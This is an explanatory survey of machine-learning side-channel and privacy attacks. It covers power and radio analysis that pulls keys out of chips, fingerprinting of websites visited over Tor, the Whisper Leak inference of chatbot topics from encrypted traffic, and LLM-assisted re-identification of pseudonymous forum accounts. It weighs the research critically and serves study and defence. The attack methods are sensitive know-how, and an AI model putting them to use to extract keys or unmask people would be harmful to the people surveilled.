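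## Extracting cryptographic keys from chips

A cryptographic key is random, so an attacker can't use language statistics to correct errors in a recovered key, as they can with text recovered from a keyboard or a screen. But a chip may use the same key thousands of times, and an attacker can measure its power use or radio emissions each time and combine the measurements.

### Why power use depends on data

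Most chips are built from circuits that draw power chiefly when a bit switches between 0 and 1. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023), which the internet company published with two academic specialists, gives the example that computing 127 + 64 takes more energy than 64 + 64, because more bits switch. When a chip overwrites a value a with a value b, Picek explains, its power use is related to

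HW(a ⊕ b),

where ⊕ compares the two values bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, and HW, the Hamming weight, counts the 1s. The same currents produce radio emissions, which a small antenna held near the chip can pick up.

Researchers first published an attack based on a chip's power use in 1999. In the easiest cases, an attacker can read the private key of a badly programmed smart card by eye from a graph of its power use. Usually the differences are too small for that, and the attacker needs statistics. To attack the widely used AES cipher with correlation power analysis, the attacker tries every value of one key byte, calculates for each how much power the chip should have used on known inputs, and picks the value that best fits many measurements. Repeating this for each byte of a 128-bit key requires comparing only 16 × 256 = 4,096 possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸.

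Attacks on unprotected chips were therefore practical without machine learning, and designers responded with two kinds of countermeasure. Masking splits a secret value v into random shares,

v = v₀ ⊕ v₁ ⊕ … ⊕ v_d,

and the chip computes on the shares instead of on v. In theory, as Batina (2023), in *AI and Side-channel analysis*, explains, someone who observes any d of the values that the chip handles learns nothing about the secret. Real chips fall short of this. If a chip sends one share and then the other over the same wires, the number of wires that switch is HW(v₀ ⊕ v₁), which is the Hamming weight of the secret itself. Adding more shares makes the attacker collect more measurements, but it also makes the computation more expensive.

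The other countermeasure, hiding, makes power use less dependent on the data or harder to interpret. For example, a designer can insert random delays or vary the chip's clock, so the same step happens at a different time in each measurement.

### From templates to deep learning

Directly attacking a well-protected chip is hard, partly because the attacker often gets few measurements with the same key. The template attack of 2002 dealt with this by moving most of the work to a copy of the chip. The attacker measures the copy while it handles known values, and records the average measurement for each value and how much it varies. These records are the templates. The attacker then calculates how well each template fits the measurements from the target, and adds up the evidence for each possible key value k:

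score(k) = log p₁(k) + log p₂(k) + … + log pₙ(k),

where pᵢ(k) is the probability of k given measurement i.

The template attack is in theory the best possible, given enough measurements of the copy. *Mind the Portability* (Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) says machine learning does better when measurements are few or noisy. Researchers began trying machine learning around 2010 and moved to deep learning in 2016, a change Cloudflare calls the big breakthrough.

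A neural network replaces the templates as the source of the probabilities, but the attacker still adds them up in the same way, so even a classifier with very low accuracy can reveal a key. Randomly guessing one of a byte's 256 values succeeds 0.4% of the time. A network that is right 1% of the time has only a small advantage over guessing, but that advantage accumulates over many measurements as long as the key stays the same.

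### What learning took over

A single measurement can contain hundreds of thousands of points, of which only a few depend on the key. Templates could handle only a small number of points, so an analyst had to choose the informative ones for each target, usually by rules of thumb. The analyst also had to align the measurements so that the same point always corresponded to the same step of the computation.

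Picek presents an experiment that shows how much of this a network can do for itself. The researchers trained many networks on public measurements of a masked AES implementation, giving them different amounts of help. For one common type of network, the results were:

| What the network received | Measurements the best network needed | Networks that recovered the key |
|---|---|---|
| Points chosen by someone who knew the masks | 1 | 99% |
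| A short stretch around those points | 87 | 35% |
| The whole measurement | 1 | 2.5% |
| The whole measurement, misaligned | 36 | 2.6% |

The best network did as well with the whole measurement as with points chosen by someone who knew the masks. It did much worse with the short stretch, which evidently left out useful information. Misalignment made the attack harder but didn't stop it. Bhasin and colleagues cite another case in which a network needed only three measurements to break a chip protected by random delays. Networks also seem to learn to undo masking. Picek describes an analysis of their inner layers that suggests they combine the two shares themselves.

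As the last column of the table shows, only about one network in 40 worked when given the whole measurement, although a simpler type succeeded 39% of the time. The analyst therefore had to search for a working network instead of the informative points, and Cloudflare notes that this search can take weeks on powerful computers. But trial and error is easier to automate than an analyst's judgement.

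A survey by Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek (2025, in *SoK*, last revised in June 2026) confirms that the best attacks can now break several targets with a single measurement and very little manual selection. It also finds that published results are hard to reproduce in full.

### Google's general-purpose attack

Most of these networks were designed for one target. In *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023), Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues at Google tried to build one that would work on many. They tested it mainly on four versions of ECDSA, a common digital signature method, running on a chip with dedicated cryptographic hardware. One version had no masking, and the other three used additive masking, multiplicative masking, or both. The group wrote all four for research, and none came from a commercial product.

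ECDSA is a harder target than AES because it uses a new secret number for every signature. The attacker can't combine thousands of measurements of one number, so they have to learn something from each measurement alone. A few bits of each number are enough, because mathematicians had already shown how to calculate the permanent private key from those bits across many signatures.

The group trained its model on one chip and tested it on another of the same type. The results for the beginning of the secret number were:

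| Masking | First byte correct, masks known in training | First byte correct, masks unknown in training | First four bits correct, masks known in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | not reported |
| Additive | 79% | 0.3% | 95% |
| Multiplicative | 66% | 23% | 96% |
| Both | 9% | not reported | 72% |

Guessing would get the first byte right 0.4% of the time and the first four bits 6% of the time. With roughly 7,800 measurements for each masked version, Bursztein and colleagues recovered the private key from all three. The strongest protection still made a large difference, since the model could predict the start of the secret number in the doubly masked version but did no better than chance on its last byte.

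The model needed little adaptation, and nobody had to select informative points or realign the measurements. After one long search for a good overall design, the group changed only eight settings for each new target, and an ordinary search program could choose them without a language-model agent. For a protected version of AES, the group estimated that this search would take less than four days on a rented server and cost under $2,500.

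Although the attack now needed little expert labour, collecting the training data was still slow. It took several weeks to several months for each version of ECDSA, and the model made no progress against the doubly masked version until it had about 110,000 training examples.

As the table's middle column shows, the researchers gave the model the copy's random masks during training in the successful attacks on additive masking and on the doubly masked version. This is a more serious limitation because an outsider who buys the same chip usually doesn't know the masks, although the chip's designer does. Without them, the model learned nothing about the additive version, but it still recovered the private key from the multiplicative one, identifying the first four bits 86% of the time.

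On AES, the same model recovered a key from a masked implementation with about 80 measurements. Specialists had needed about 60, after narrowing each measurement to its most informative 1.5%. The model identified the key-dependent masked values only 1.2% of the time, so it succeeded almost entirely by adding up weak evidence. It failed on two other protected AES implementations from a 2023 competition. Using as many measurements as the best entries, it left roughly 2⁷⁰ to 2⁹⁰ possible keys to try, while the competition required fewer than 2⁶⁸.

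Bursztein and colleagues also ran two earlier neural network designs on their own measurements. These scored 91% and 100% on the version without masking but failed on the one with additive masking, which is good evidence that the new design was better than older neural networks. The group reports no template attack on the same data, so the comparison does not show how much deep learning improved on statistical profiling.

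### The dispute over Kyber

Kyber, a method for agreeing on a secret key, should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST chose it after a six-year competition and has since standardised it as ML-KEM. In early 2023 a news article reported that AI had helped to "crack" Kyber. It described a paper by Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner, who had used neural networks to attack a masked implementation by measuring its power use.

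The paper's result was narrower than the headline implied. According to Cloudflare, the researchers had written the masked implementation themselves. With two shares, they recovered the agreed key 0.12% of the time from a single measurement and 78% of the time from four. With six shares, they recovered it 0.5% of the time from four measurements and 87% of the time from 20.

Cloudflare replied that Kyber itself was not broken. A mathematical flaw in the scheme would endanger everyone who used it, whereas this attack endangered one implementation on a device that the attacker could measure. The conditions were also favourable:

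- The attack exploited a step that researchers had described as leaky in 2016, and had named as a risk for masked Kyber in 2020.

- The chip ran slowly, at 24 megahertz.

- The 150,000 training measurements came in equal parts from versions with two, three, four, five and six shares, so that the network could learn each version from the one before. A real product would hardly let an attacker choose the number of shares.

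Cloudflare had already deployed Kyber around the world and had an interest in defending it. But Batina and Picek, the two academics who co-wrote the reply, work on attacks of this kind, and their complaint was about the reporting, not the paper. The reply is right about the scheme, but the result is still worrying for masking, because when the number of shares tripled, the attacker needed only about five times as many measurements for a similar chance of success.

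Cloudflare suggested processing several bits at once as one remedy. Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova, in *A Side-Channel Attack on a Bitsliced Higher-Order Masked CRYSTALS-Kyber Implementation*, attacked an implementation that does this and found new weaknesses where it converts from one kind of masking to another. Ben El Haj Soulami, Connan and Duquesne (2026), in *Full Secret Key Recovery of First-order Masked Crystals-Kyber implementation*, also attacked masked Kyber. They combined evidence from several decryption requests to recover the long-term key despite heavy noise, but only in simulation.

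### Physical access and a copy of the device

All these attacks require measuring the chip, which usually means having physical access to it. Cloudflare says that power attacks are widely considered infeasible except against especially exposed devices, such as smart cards and the security modules that store keys for banks and other companies. Phones and servers have much faster processors, which are harder to measure. Someone with physical access to a server also has easier options, such as tapping the connection to its memory. Hertzbleed is a partial exception to the need for physical access. It relies on a processor slowing down according to the power it uses, which an attacker can sometimes observe remotely as a difference in timing. Cloudflare says the Kyber attack was far from working remotely in this way.

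Most of the attacks also need a similar device to learn from. Many researchers have trained and tested on the same device, which makes the attack look easier than it is. Bhasin and colleagues found that when both the device and the key differed between training and attack, their best attack needed more than 20 times as many measurements as when both were the same. Template attacks have this problem too. The group cites one on a wireless keyboard's encryption that always succeeded on the keyboard it had learned from but only 28% of the time on another.

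Much of the difficulty arose because researchers kept whichever network did best on further measurements from the training device, which favoured networks that had learned that device's quirks. Bhasin and colleagues instead trained and selected networks on several devices, which eliminated the penalty in their tests. But Wu, Won and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation Analysis for Multi-Device Deep Learning-Based Physical Side-Channel Analysis*, point out that several copies of a device may be hard to obtain.

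A model trained on one chip doesn't always lose much accuracy on another. Bursztein and colleagues trained on a single chip, and on multiplicative masking their model identified the first byte 66% of the time on both that chip and a second one. On additive masking, accuracy fell from about 85% on the first chip to 79% on the second. But they measured both chips' power use through a fixed connection on the same type of test board, so the two sets of measurements were about as consistent as they could be.

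Radio measurements vary more because the attacker has to place an antenna by hand over a chip less than a centimetre across. In 2024, Ninan, Nimmo and colleagues collected 3 million of these measurements for *A Second Look at the Portability of Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks*, with the antenna in nine positions over several chips. None of the chips used masking, though some of the measurements included random delays. Methods for adapting a network to a new chip helped, but none was consistently the best, and those that worked on simple chips did not necessarily work on more complex ones. In some cases, all of them did worse than correlation power analysis, which requires neither machine learning nor a copy of the target chip.

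Ninan and colleagues also describe two mistakes that have exaggerated earlier results. Some researchers adapted their networks using measurements from the target labelled with the correct answers, which an attacker would have only if they already knew the key. Others did not count the measurements used for adaptation. If a network needs 2,000 measurements to adjust to a new chip and 100 more to find the key, the attack takes 2,100 measurements.

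Newer methods try to work without a copy of the target chip. They train on measurements from the target itself, using inputs the attacker knows in place of the secret values. In a comparison that Picek presents, one such method recovered part of the key in all five public datasets tested, under at least one of two assumptions about how the chip leaks, while correlation power analysis recovered none. Such methods could eventually remove the need for a second device, though Picek still lists learning without labelled examples as one of the field's big challenges, along with "real-world applicability".

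### Designers and certification laboratories

A chip's designer has as many copies as needed and knows the masks, and so avoids two of the main difficulties an outsider faces. Certification laboratories, which test security products before they go on sale, work under similar conditions. Bhasin and colleagues say these laboratories evaluate hundreds of products on the assumption that an attacker has a copy to learn from. According to Batina, certification bodies have required tests with deep learning since 2017.

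*Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, describes machine learning as well established in this field and generally most effective when combined with expert knowledge of where a system might leak. In 2018 the agency's team won two categories of an international competition by pairing a neural network with a conventional logic-solving program. The team adapted the network for the 2020 competition and won every prize awarded. The BSI has since added a guide to machine-learning attacks to its guidelines for certifying products.

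Bursztein and colleagues built their model so that engineers without specialist knowledge could test a countermeasure within days, while the design could still change. They expected specialists to keep finding weaknesses that a general model misses. Cloudflare would like attacks to become stronger and easier to use, because they would then give a better estimate of how much a device leaks.

An automatic test can also miss a real weakness. *How to fool a black box machine learning based side-channel security evaluation* (Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Bronchain and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is easy to design a chip that passes a machine-learning test when the tester has no inside knowledge, even though an informed attacker could recover the key from the same number of measurements. Similarly, in Google's work, a laboratory that didn't know the masks would have found no leak in the version with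 additive masking, but the researchers, who knew them during training, recovered its private key.

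## Inferring activity from encrypted traffic

Internet providers and owners of Wi-Fi hotspots can record encrypted traffic without going near the user, because it passes through their equipment. Extracting a key from a chip, by contrast, usually requires holding the chip. The main obstacle to inferring activity from encrypted traffic is false alarms, since almost nothing people do online interests the observer.

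### What Tor hides and what it leaks

Tor adds a layer of encryption for each of the three relays that traffic passes through. Only the first relay, called the guard, receives the user's internet address, and only the last, called the exit, receives the website's. An observer at any one point therefore cannot link a person to a website by reading addresses.

Tor also packs all traffic into cells of about 512 bytes, so the size of an individual cell gives nothing away. But the number, order and timing of the cells still depend on the page. A page full of photographs brings long runs of incoming cells, while a short page of text brings only a few. Researchers usually write a recording as a sequence such as

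+1, −1, −1, −1, +1, −1, …,

where +1 is a cell that the user sends and −1 is one that the user receives. An attacker trains a classifier on recordings of their own visits to a page, then runs it on the traffic between the victim and the guard. The victim's internet provider can record that traffic, and so can whoever operates the guard. Tor keeps using the same few guards for months, so a malicious one can observe the same person for a long time.

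### Better features, then deep learning

Machine learning was part of these attacks early on, but at first it hardly worked against Tor. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam et al., 2018) recounts that the first attempt identified only 3% of visits in a closed world of 775 sites, because it relied on message lengths, which Tor makes uniform. In 2011 another group reached 55% on the same recordings by giving its classifier better features, which are quantities calculated from each recording, such as the total volume and the number of bursts in each direction. By 2016 three attacks with richer features had each reached about 91% using older kinds of classifier, so most of the improvement came from researchers' choice of features.

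These percentages came from artificial browsing. Typically, a program loaded home pages one at a time, over one connection and with one version of the browser, and researchers trained and tested on recordings from the same period. In 2014 Juarez and colleagues objected that such tests left out much of what makes real browsing hard to classify. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) summarises their critique, reporting that accuracy dropped significantly once they allowed for a realistic number of sites, different browser versions and settings, inner pages and multiple tabs, different network locations, and pages that change over time.

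Deep learning removed the need to choose features by hand, but it did not address these objections. In 2017 Rimmer and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 recordings per site and identified 96.3% of visits, although Sirinam and Juarez report that the network did not outperform the best older attacks. Their own network, Deep Fingerprinting, used only the order of outgoing and incoming cells and reached 98.3% accuracy in a closed world of 95 sites, with 1,000 recordings of each. In an open world with 20,000 other sites, its precision was 0.99 and its recall 0.94.

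Deep Fingerprinting also defeated WTF-PAD, a defence that Juarez had helped design. WTF-PAD inserts dummy cells during gaps in traffic to disguise the bursts. It adds about 54% to the amount of data sent but does not delay pages. Earlier attacks had stayed below 30% accuracy against it, but Deep Fingerprinting identified more than 90% of the protected visits.

Another defence, Walkie-Talkie, limited Deep Fingerprinting to 49.7% accuracy. It makes the browser and the server take turns sending, then adds dummy cells so that two or more sites produce the same pattern. If two sites match exactly, a classifier can only guess between them and is right half the time.

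Attacks have improved since then. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, ran 11 attacks on recordings altered by WTF-PAD, Walkie-Talkie or a third defence, chosen at random for each recording. Deep Fingerprinting identified 70% of visits, and a 2023 attack called Robust Fingerprinting identified 96%. Walkie-Talkie altered about a third of the recordings, so an attack that got only half of those right could have scored at most about 83% overall. Walkie-Talkie therefore evidently gave less protection against Robust Fingerprinting than was measured in 2018. Deng and colleagues attribute the better results to timing, which dummy cells disturb much less than they do the order of cells.

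### Testing on real users' traffic

In all these experiments, researchers still staged the visits, because someone watching a guard cannot see which site a real user is visiting and so cannot check a classifier's answers. Cherubin and colleagues instead ran an exit relay, where they could see the name of each site but not who was visiting it. During one week in July 2020, they tested a classifier on 3.9 million recordings of real traffic to more than 670,000 sites, updating it as they went.

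Accuracy fell as the attacker watched more sites, from above 95% for 5 popular sites to below 80% for 25 and below 60% for 100. Accuracy also tends to overstate the attack's success, because it counts visits to other sites that the classifier correctly ignored.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor results on most sites. On a second list of 1,000 sampled sites, 307 of which appeared in the traffic, accuracy was again about 60%, but the classifier missed more than three-quarters of the visits to each of 262 of those 307 sites. A few popular, easily recognised sites had raised the average. The researchers suspect that visits to the most prominent of these were really Tor Browser checking for updates.

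Cherubin and colleagues also compared training on staged visits with training on real ones. For the most favourable set of five sites, the classifier's average precision (its precision averaged over different levels of recall) was 0.52 when trained on real visits and 0.03 when trained on staged ones. They concluded that an attacker might succeed in watching for a handful of sites but could not monitor people's browsing in general.

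The group stored no individual recordings, to protect users, so nobody could repeat the test. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) addressed this in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* with a dataset that other researchers can use. Over 13 weeks in 2023, they recorded 13.9 million circuits, the paths through three relays that Tor sets up for its users' connections. They replaced the names of the 1.14 million sites with codes that nobody can reverse.

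These recordings look very different from laboratory ones. Half of the circuits carried 25 cells or fewer, at most about 10 kilobytes. More than 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes, so most circuits probably did not carry a complete page. Each site also made up a much smaller share of the traffic. Among sites with at least 30 longer recordings, the typical one accounted for about 1 visit in 2,000, compared with 1 in 100 and 1 in 250 in two laboratory datasets.

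Deng and colleagues used the genuine recordings for the open-world part of their evaluation. They trained on about 100 recordings from each of 100 target sites, and tested on another 100 from each site and 20,000 from other sites. The best attack had a precision of 50.3% when half of the visits were to target sites and 36.3% when a sixth were, so roughly half to two-thirds of its identifications were wrong even at base rates this favourable to the attacker.

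In March 2026 Shadbeh and colleagues reported a much stronger attack. They ran a guard and used its real users' traffic as the background, without storing those users' addresses or trying to find out which sites they visited. For the target visits, the group's own computers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom repeatedly loaded 103 pages from sites ranked just outside the 10,000 most popular. After training on the Australian visits, Deep Fingerprinting had a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 on the Canadian ones. There were ten background visits for every target visit, a base rate of about 9%.

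Shadbeh and colleagues ran five attacks on the same recordings, so their results also show what deep learning contributed. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Attack | Trained and tested on both countries | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| k-fingerprinting (2016), decision trees | 0.970, 0.915 | 0.717, 0.307 |
| Deep Fingerprinting (2018), order of cells only | 0.979, 0.966 | 0.956, 0.922 |
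| Tik-Tok (2019), order and timing | 0.980, 0.948 | 0.901, 0.844 |
| Robust Fingerprinting (2023), counts of cells in short time slots | 0.980, 0.968 | 0.089, 0.031 |
| Holmes (2024), early part of the page load | 0.950, 0.956 | 0.176, 0.004 |

When the training data included both connections, the decision trees did almost as well as the neural networks. On a connection absent from the training data, the decision trees found 31% of target visits and Deep Fingerprinting found 92%, but the two newest neural networks found almost none. Those two rely on fine timing, which differed between Australia and Canada, while Deep Fingerprinting ignores timing. The traffic features an attack measured mattered more than whether it used deep learning, much as in 2011.

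### Why the studies disagree

Both of the latest studies used real traffic, but they used it differently:

| | Deng and colleagues | Shadbeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target visits in the test | Real | Staged |
| What the classifier had to recognise | Any visit to a site | One particular page |
| Where the researchers recorded | At exits | At a guard |
| Training examples per target | About 100 | About 200 |
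| Best precision | 50.3% at a base rate of 50%; 36.3% at 17% | 95.6% at 9% |

Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three reasons why attacks succeeded in their study but failed in the earlier one by Cherubin and colleagues. The earlier group trained on traffic from an exit relay for an attack at a guard relay, where cells arrive with different timing and sometimes in a different order. It labelled visits by site, although pages on the same site can produce very different traffic. It also had as few as ten training examples for some sites.

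They do not discuss Deng and colleagues' test, but their explanation can be checked against it. The change of position cannot explain that test's result, because its training and test recordings both came from exits. A shortage of examples is also unlikely to explain it, since Deep Fingerprinting found 90% of target visits in the 2026 study with only 70 examples per page. The most likely explanation is that the two groups gave their classifiers different tasks.

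When a classifier has to recognise a whole site, one label covers the home page, the inner pages and, in the genuine dataset, connections that ended after a few kilobytes. These may have very little in common for the classifier to learn. Shadbeh and colleagues' classifier had to recognise the same page each time, loaded by the same program with nothing else open. An attacker trying to find out who reads a particular guide for protesters faces a similar problem, while one who wants to know who uses a large news site faces a problem more like Deng and colleagues'.

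Even for single pages, nobody has shown that the attack works on real visits. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that staged visits are a fair substitute because Tor Browser gives users nearly identical settings and deletes cookies when it closes. They acknowledge that real users also interrupt pages and open several at once. Cherubin and colleagues got a very low score when they trained on staged visits, which is a reason for caution, although that score may also be partly due to labelling by site. Shadbeh and colleagues say the next step is to test the attack on correctly labelled real visits.

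### Precision at one visit in a thousand

A base rate of 9% might suit someone already under suspicion, but not Tor's users in general. Shadbeh and colleagues deliberately chose unpopular pages, and estimated that a random visit would reach any one of them at most once in 10,000 times. To see how their attack would do at a lower base rate, one can work back from the published figures to the false-alarm rate f. With ten background visits for every target visit,

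0.956 = 0.922 ÷ (0.922 + 10 × f),

so f is about 0.0042, or 0.4%. If only 1 visit in 1,000 is to a target page, there are 999 others for each one, and

precision = 0.922 ÷ (0.922 + 999 × 0.0042) ≈ 0.18.

In 100,000 visits, the attack would correctly flag about 92 of the 100 that mattered and wrongly flag about 420 others.

This calculation counts every error as a false alarm, including target pages that the classifier mistook for other target pages. Those errors do not multiply as unrelated traffic grows. The group also reports a precision of 0.987 with equal numbers of target and background visits, which lets us separate the two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate is then about 0.34%, and precision is about 21% when one visit in 1,000 is to a target page.

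An attacker can increase precision by accepting lower recall. In another of the group's experiments, the attack had a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, which would mean a precision of about 31%. At the strictest setting, the false-alarm rate was about 0.05%, and the attack still correctly identified at least three-quarters of the visits to most of the pages. If overall recall at that setting were between 50% and 80%, precision would be between about 50% and 62%.

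Perry's 2013 example, at the same base rate, had about 10% precision at 60% recall. The attack has improved since then, and the new figures come from real background traffic. With one correct alarm in five, or even one in two, the attack would still be more useful for choosing whom to watch than for proving a case.

The same calculation gives much worse results for attacks on whole sites. If the two precision figures for Deng and colleagues' best attack come from the same classifier setting, the attack's precision at a base rate of one visit in 1,000 would be about 0.5%.

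### Ageing pages, open tabs and split traffic

Some difficulties that Juarez and colleagues raised in 2014 persist. Web pages change, so a classifier trained on old versions misses more visits over time. In Shadbeh and colleagues' test, Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell from 95% to 81% after two months and to 58% after six. Its precision fell less, from 98.5% to 83.6%.

Deng and colleagues followed 102 sites for 16 months in a closed world and found a similar decline. The best attack, Robust Fingerprinting, identified 69% of the later visits. When they retrained it with ten fresh examples per site, it reached 81% on recordings made after about nine months and 70% after sixteen. An attacker can collect fresh examples automatically, so the attack takes more work as the training data ages but remains possible.

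Sessions with several open tabs are harder to attack, because the traffic of different pages is mixed together. When Deng and colleagues tested the attacks on sessions with two to five tabs, one designed for multiple tabs had an average precision score of 0.78. Robust Fingerprinting, which had performed best against defences and ageing, scored 0.03.

A guard has an advantage over an internet provider. Tor Browser uses a separate circuit for each site, and the guard can tell the circuits apart, while a provider sees them all in a single encrypted stream. When Shadbeh and colleagues withheld the circuit information from Deep Fingerprinting, its precision fell only slightly, to 0.936, and its recall to 0.905. But the staged visits in that test did not include other open tabs, so the test probably understates how hard the attack is for a provider.

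Tor has also changed since the group recorded the traffic for its main result. To relieve congestion, a feature called Conflux now splits a page's traffic between two circuits that use different guards. A guard on only one of those circuits often misses most of the page. Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell to 29% and its precision to 56%.

A fast guard can recover much of the loss, because Conflux prefers the circuit that responds sooner. When the researchers delayed the competing guards by 128 milliseconds, Robust Fingerprinting found 88% of target visits at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Conflux does not hinder the user's internet provider, because both circuits run over the user's connection.

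### From web pages to AI assistants

Traffic to AI chatbots can reveal something that Tor conceals, the size of each message. Most chatbots send a reply in pieces while the model is still generating it, so that the user does not have to wait for the whole text. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The encryption that websites normally use hides what a message contains but not how long it is:

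size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

If every token travels in its own message, an eavesdropper can work out the length of each token in the reply.

In 2024 Weiss and colleagues showed that these lengths could reveal the reply itself. They trained a language model to turn a sequence of lengths, such as 4, 5, 3, 1, 6, into plausible sentences. Many sentences fit a short sequence, but far fewer fit a long one and still make sense, which narrows the possibilities, as it does for typed text recovered from keyboard sounds. When Microsoft announced Whisper Leak in November 2025, it said this earlier method could reconstruct the reply in many cases. Cloudflare responded to the 2024 finding by adding text of random length to each message from its own AI services.

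Whisper Leak looks for less, only the topic of the user's question, and so it can work even when a chatbot groups several tokens into one message. The 100% precision that McDonald and Bar Or projected for 17 of their 28 models, at 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, is part of a wider set of projections:

| Recall | Models with 100% precision | Precision for the other models |
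|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.1% to 2.3% |
| 10% | 17 | 0.1% to 4.0% |
| 20% | 17 | 0.1% to 1.5% |
| 50% | 8 | 0% to 10.5% |

Nearly all the projected precisions are either perfect or very poor, probably because the test was small. Four models have the same precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce. That is a fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions in the experiment. A projected precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of about that size.

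If so, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 800, not the 1 in 4,000 that zero false alarms on all 11,716 questions would have allowed. At that rate and 20% recall, fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering. Microsoft acknowledged that the precision figures were projections limited by its test data, but called the attack "a practical threat, not just a theoretical one". The experiment shows convincingly that a topic leaves a recognisable pattern in the traffic, but not that an eavesdropper could reliably pick out one conversation in 10,000.

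The test conditions were also fairly simple. McDonald and Bar Or tested one topic, asked one question per conversation, and sent every question from computers they rented. They drew the unrelated questions at random from the question-and-answer site Quora, so few can have been about neighbouring subjects such as tax fraud, which would be harder to tell apart from the tested topic.

Some of the simplifications may have weakened the attack. Longer conversations would give an eavesdropper more traffic to analyze, and in a larger experiment on one model, accuracy kept rising with more training data.

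The attack did not depend on deep learning. A classifier built from decision trees, an older method, came within six percentage points of the best result on 26 of the 28 models. The leak arose mainly from the way chatbots send their replies.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft later copied, adds random text of varying length to each message, and Mistral's works similarly. Other providers had declined to make changes or not replied by November 2025.

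Random text protects only partially because it hides the length of each token but not the timing of the messages. On one Microsoft-hosted model, it lowered the attack's average precision from 97.5% to 92.9%. This drop may understate the protection, because the test data contained almost as many target questions as unrelated ones. With 10,000 unrelated questions for each target question, the attack on an unprotected model with a similar score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall, though it still had no false alarms at 5% recall. This gives some support to Microsoft's view that the fix leaves no practical risk, at least from the attacks it tested.

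In a simulation, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models. Adding fake messages also helped, but doubled or tripled the traffic.

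## Identifying the people behind pseudonymous accounts

Forum posts are public, whereas encrypted traffic has to be recorded along its route before anyone can analyse it. A pseudonymous account hides only its owner's name. Re-identification means working out that name or showing that two accounts belong to the same person.

### Few facts identify a person

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) examined a list of 54,805 voters in five postcode areas. Two sexes, five postcodes and every birth date over 100 years give 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 combinations, nearly seven for each voter. If every combination were equally likely, about 86% of voters would have a unique one.

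Sweeney estimated that the combination of postcode, sex and date of birth was unique for 87% of people in the United States, according to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. The figure was 53% using town instead of postcode, and 18% using county. Golle repeated the postcode calculation on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

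Putting a name to a unique combination of facts requires a named record with the same facts. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* recounts that Sweeney found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, because a voter list gave the same three facts about him. She later tried to name volunteers in a DNA research project. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of them had given all three facts, and that she named 241 of those, or 42%. Of these names, 97% were right when nicknames were counted as matches. The other volunteers presumably matched no entry in the public records she used, or more than one.

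People's tastes can also identify them. Netflix had published 500,000 subscribers' film ratings without names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) compared these ratings with the public Internet Movie Database and found the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences. Their method tolerates errors in what the attacker knows and gives more weight to obscure films. In one later version, a matching film rated by ten people counts almost five times as much as one rated by 100,000.

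### Why most accounts stayed anonymous

These methods need data in a table, such as a column of postcodes or star ratings. Someone who mentions a flooded cellar, a thesis on beetles and a daughter starting school has revealed a lot about themselves, but a program built to compare ratings can't use any of it. A skilled investigator can work from such details but needs hours for each person. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026), investigators have therefore reserved this work for high-value targets.

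Stylometry, which recognises authors by their writing style, works on prose. But it is meant to ignore what people write about, which is often the most revealing part. A long-running series of stylometry competitions has also used collections of only around 100 authors.

### With and without language models

Lermen and colleagues used large language models (LLMs) to read the posts. Their method extracts facts about the writer, searches a large set of candidates for similar people, and then checks whether the most promising one matches. If no candidate seems to match, it gives no answer.

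For their main comparison, they took 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn page, an online CV, from their profile on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, and then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. Each column gives the recall possible at that level of precision:

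| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix method, adapted to jobs, skills and places | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extracting and searching | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Extracting, searching and checking | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The search narrowed the set of candidate accounts but often failed to rank the right one first, so nearly all of the gain at 99% precision came from checking the candidates.

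The baseline's 0.1% represents a single person and probably understates what older software can do. The adapted Netflix method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but gave no reliable way to tell which of its answers to trust. It was designed for film ratings, and the group did not use stylometry as a baseline. However, the baseline also benefited from a language model, which had extracted the facts from the Hacker News posts.

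The 45.1% recall at 99% precision is based on about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones, so a few more high-confidence errors would lower it considerably. When the group varied the number of candidates, recall at 99% precision was only 33.0% with the same 89,000 accounts. Recall at 90% precision is safer to rely on, because the two analyses agree on it to within about a percentage point.

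A test on Reddit was fairer to the Netflix method because it concerned films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who had posted in both the main film forum and smaller ones, and treated each person's two sets of posts as separate accounts. Both methods received the same input, opinions about films extracted from the posts. At 99% precision, recall rose only from 0% with the Netflix method to 2.8% with the newer one.

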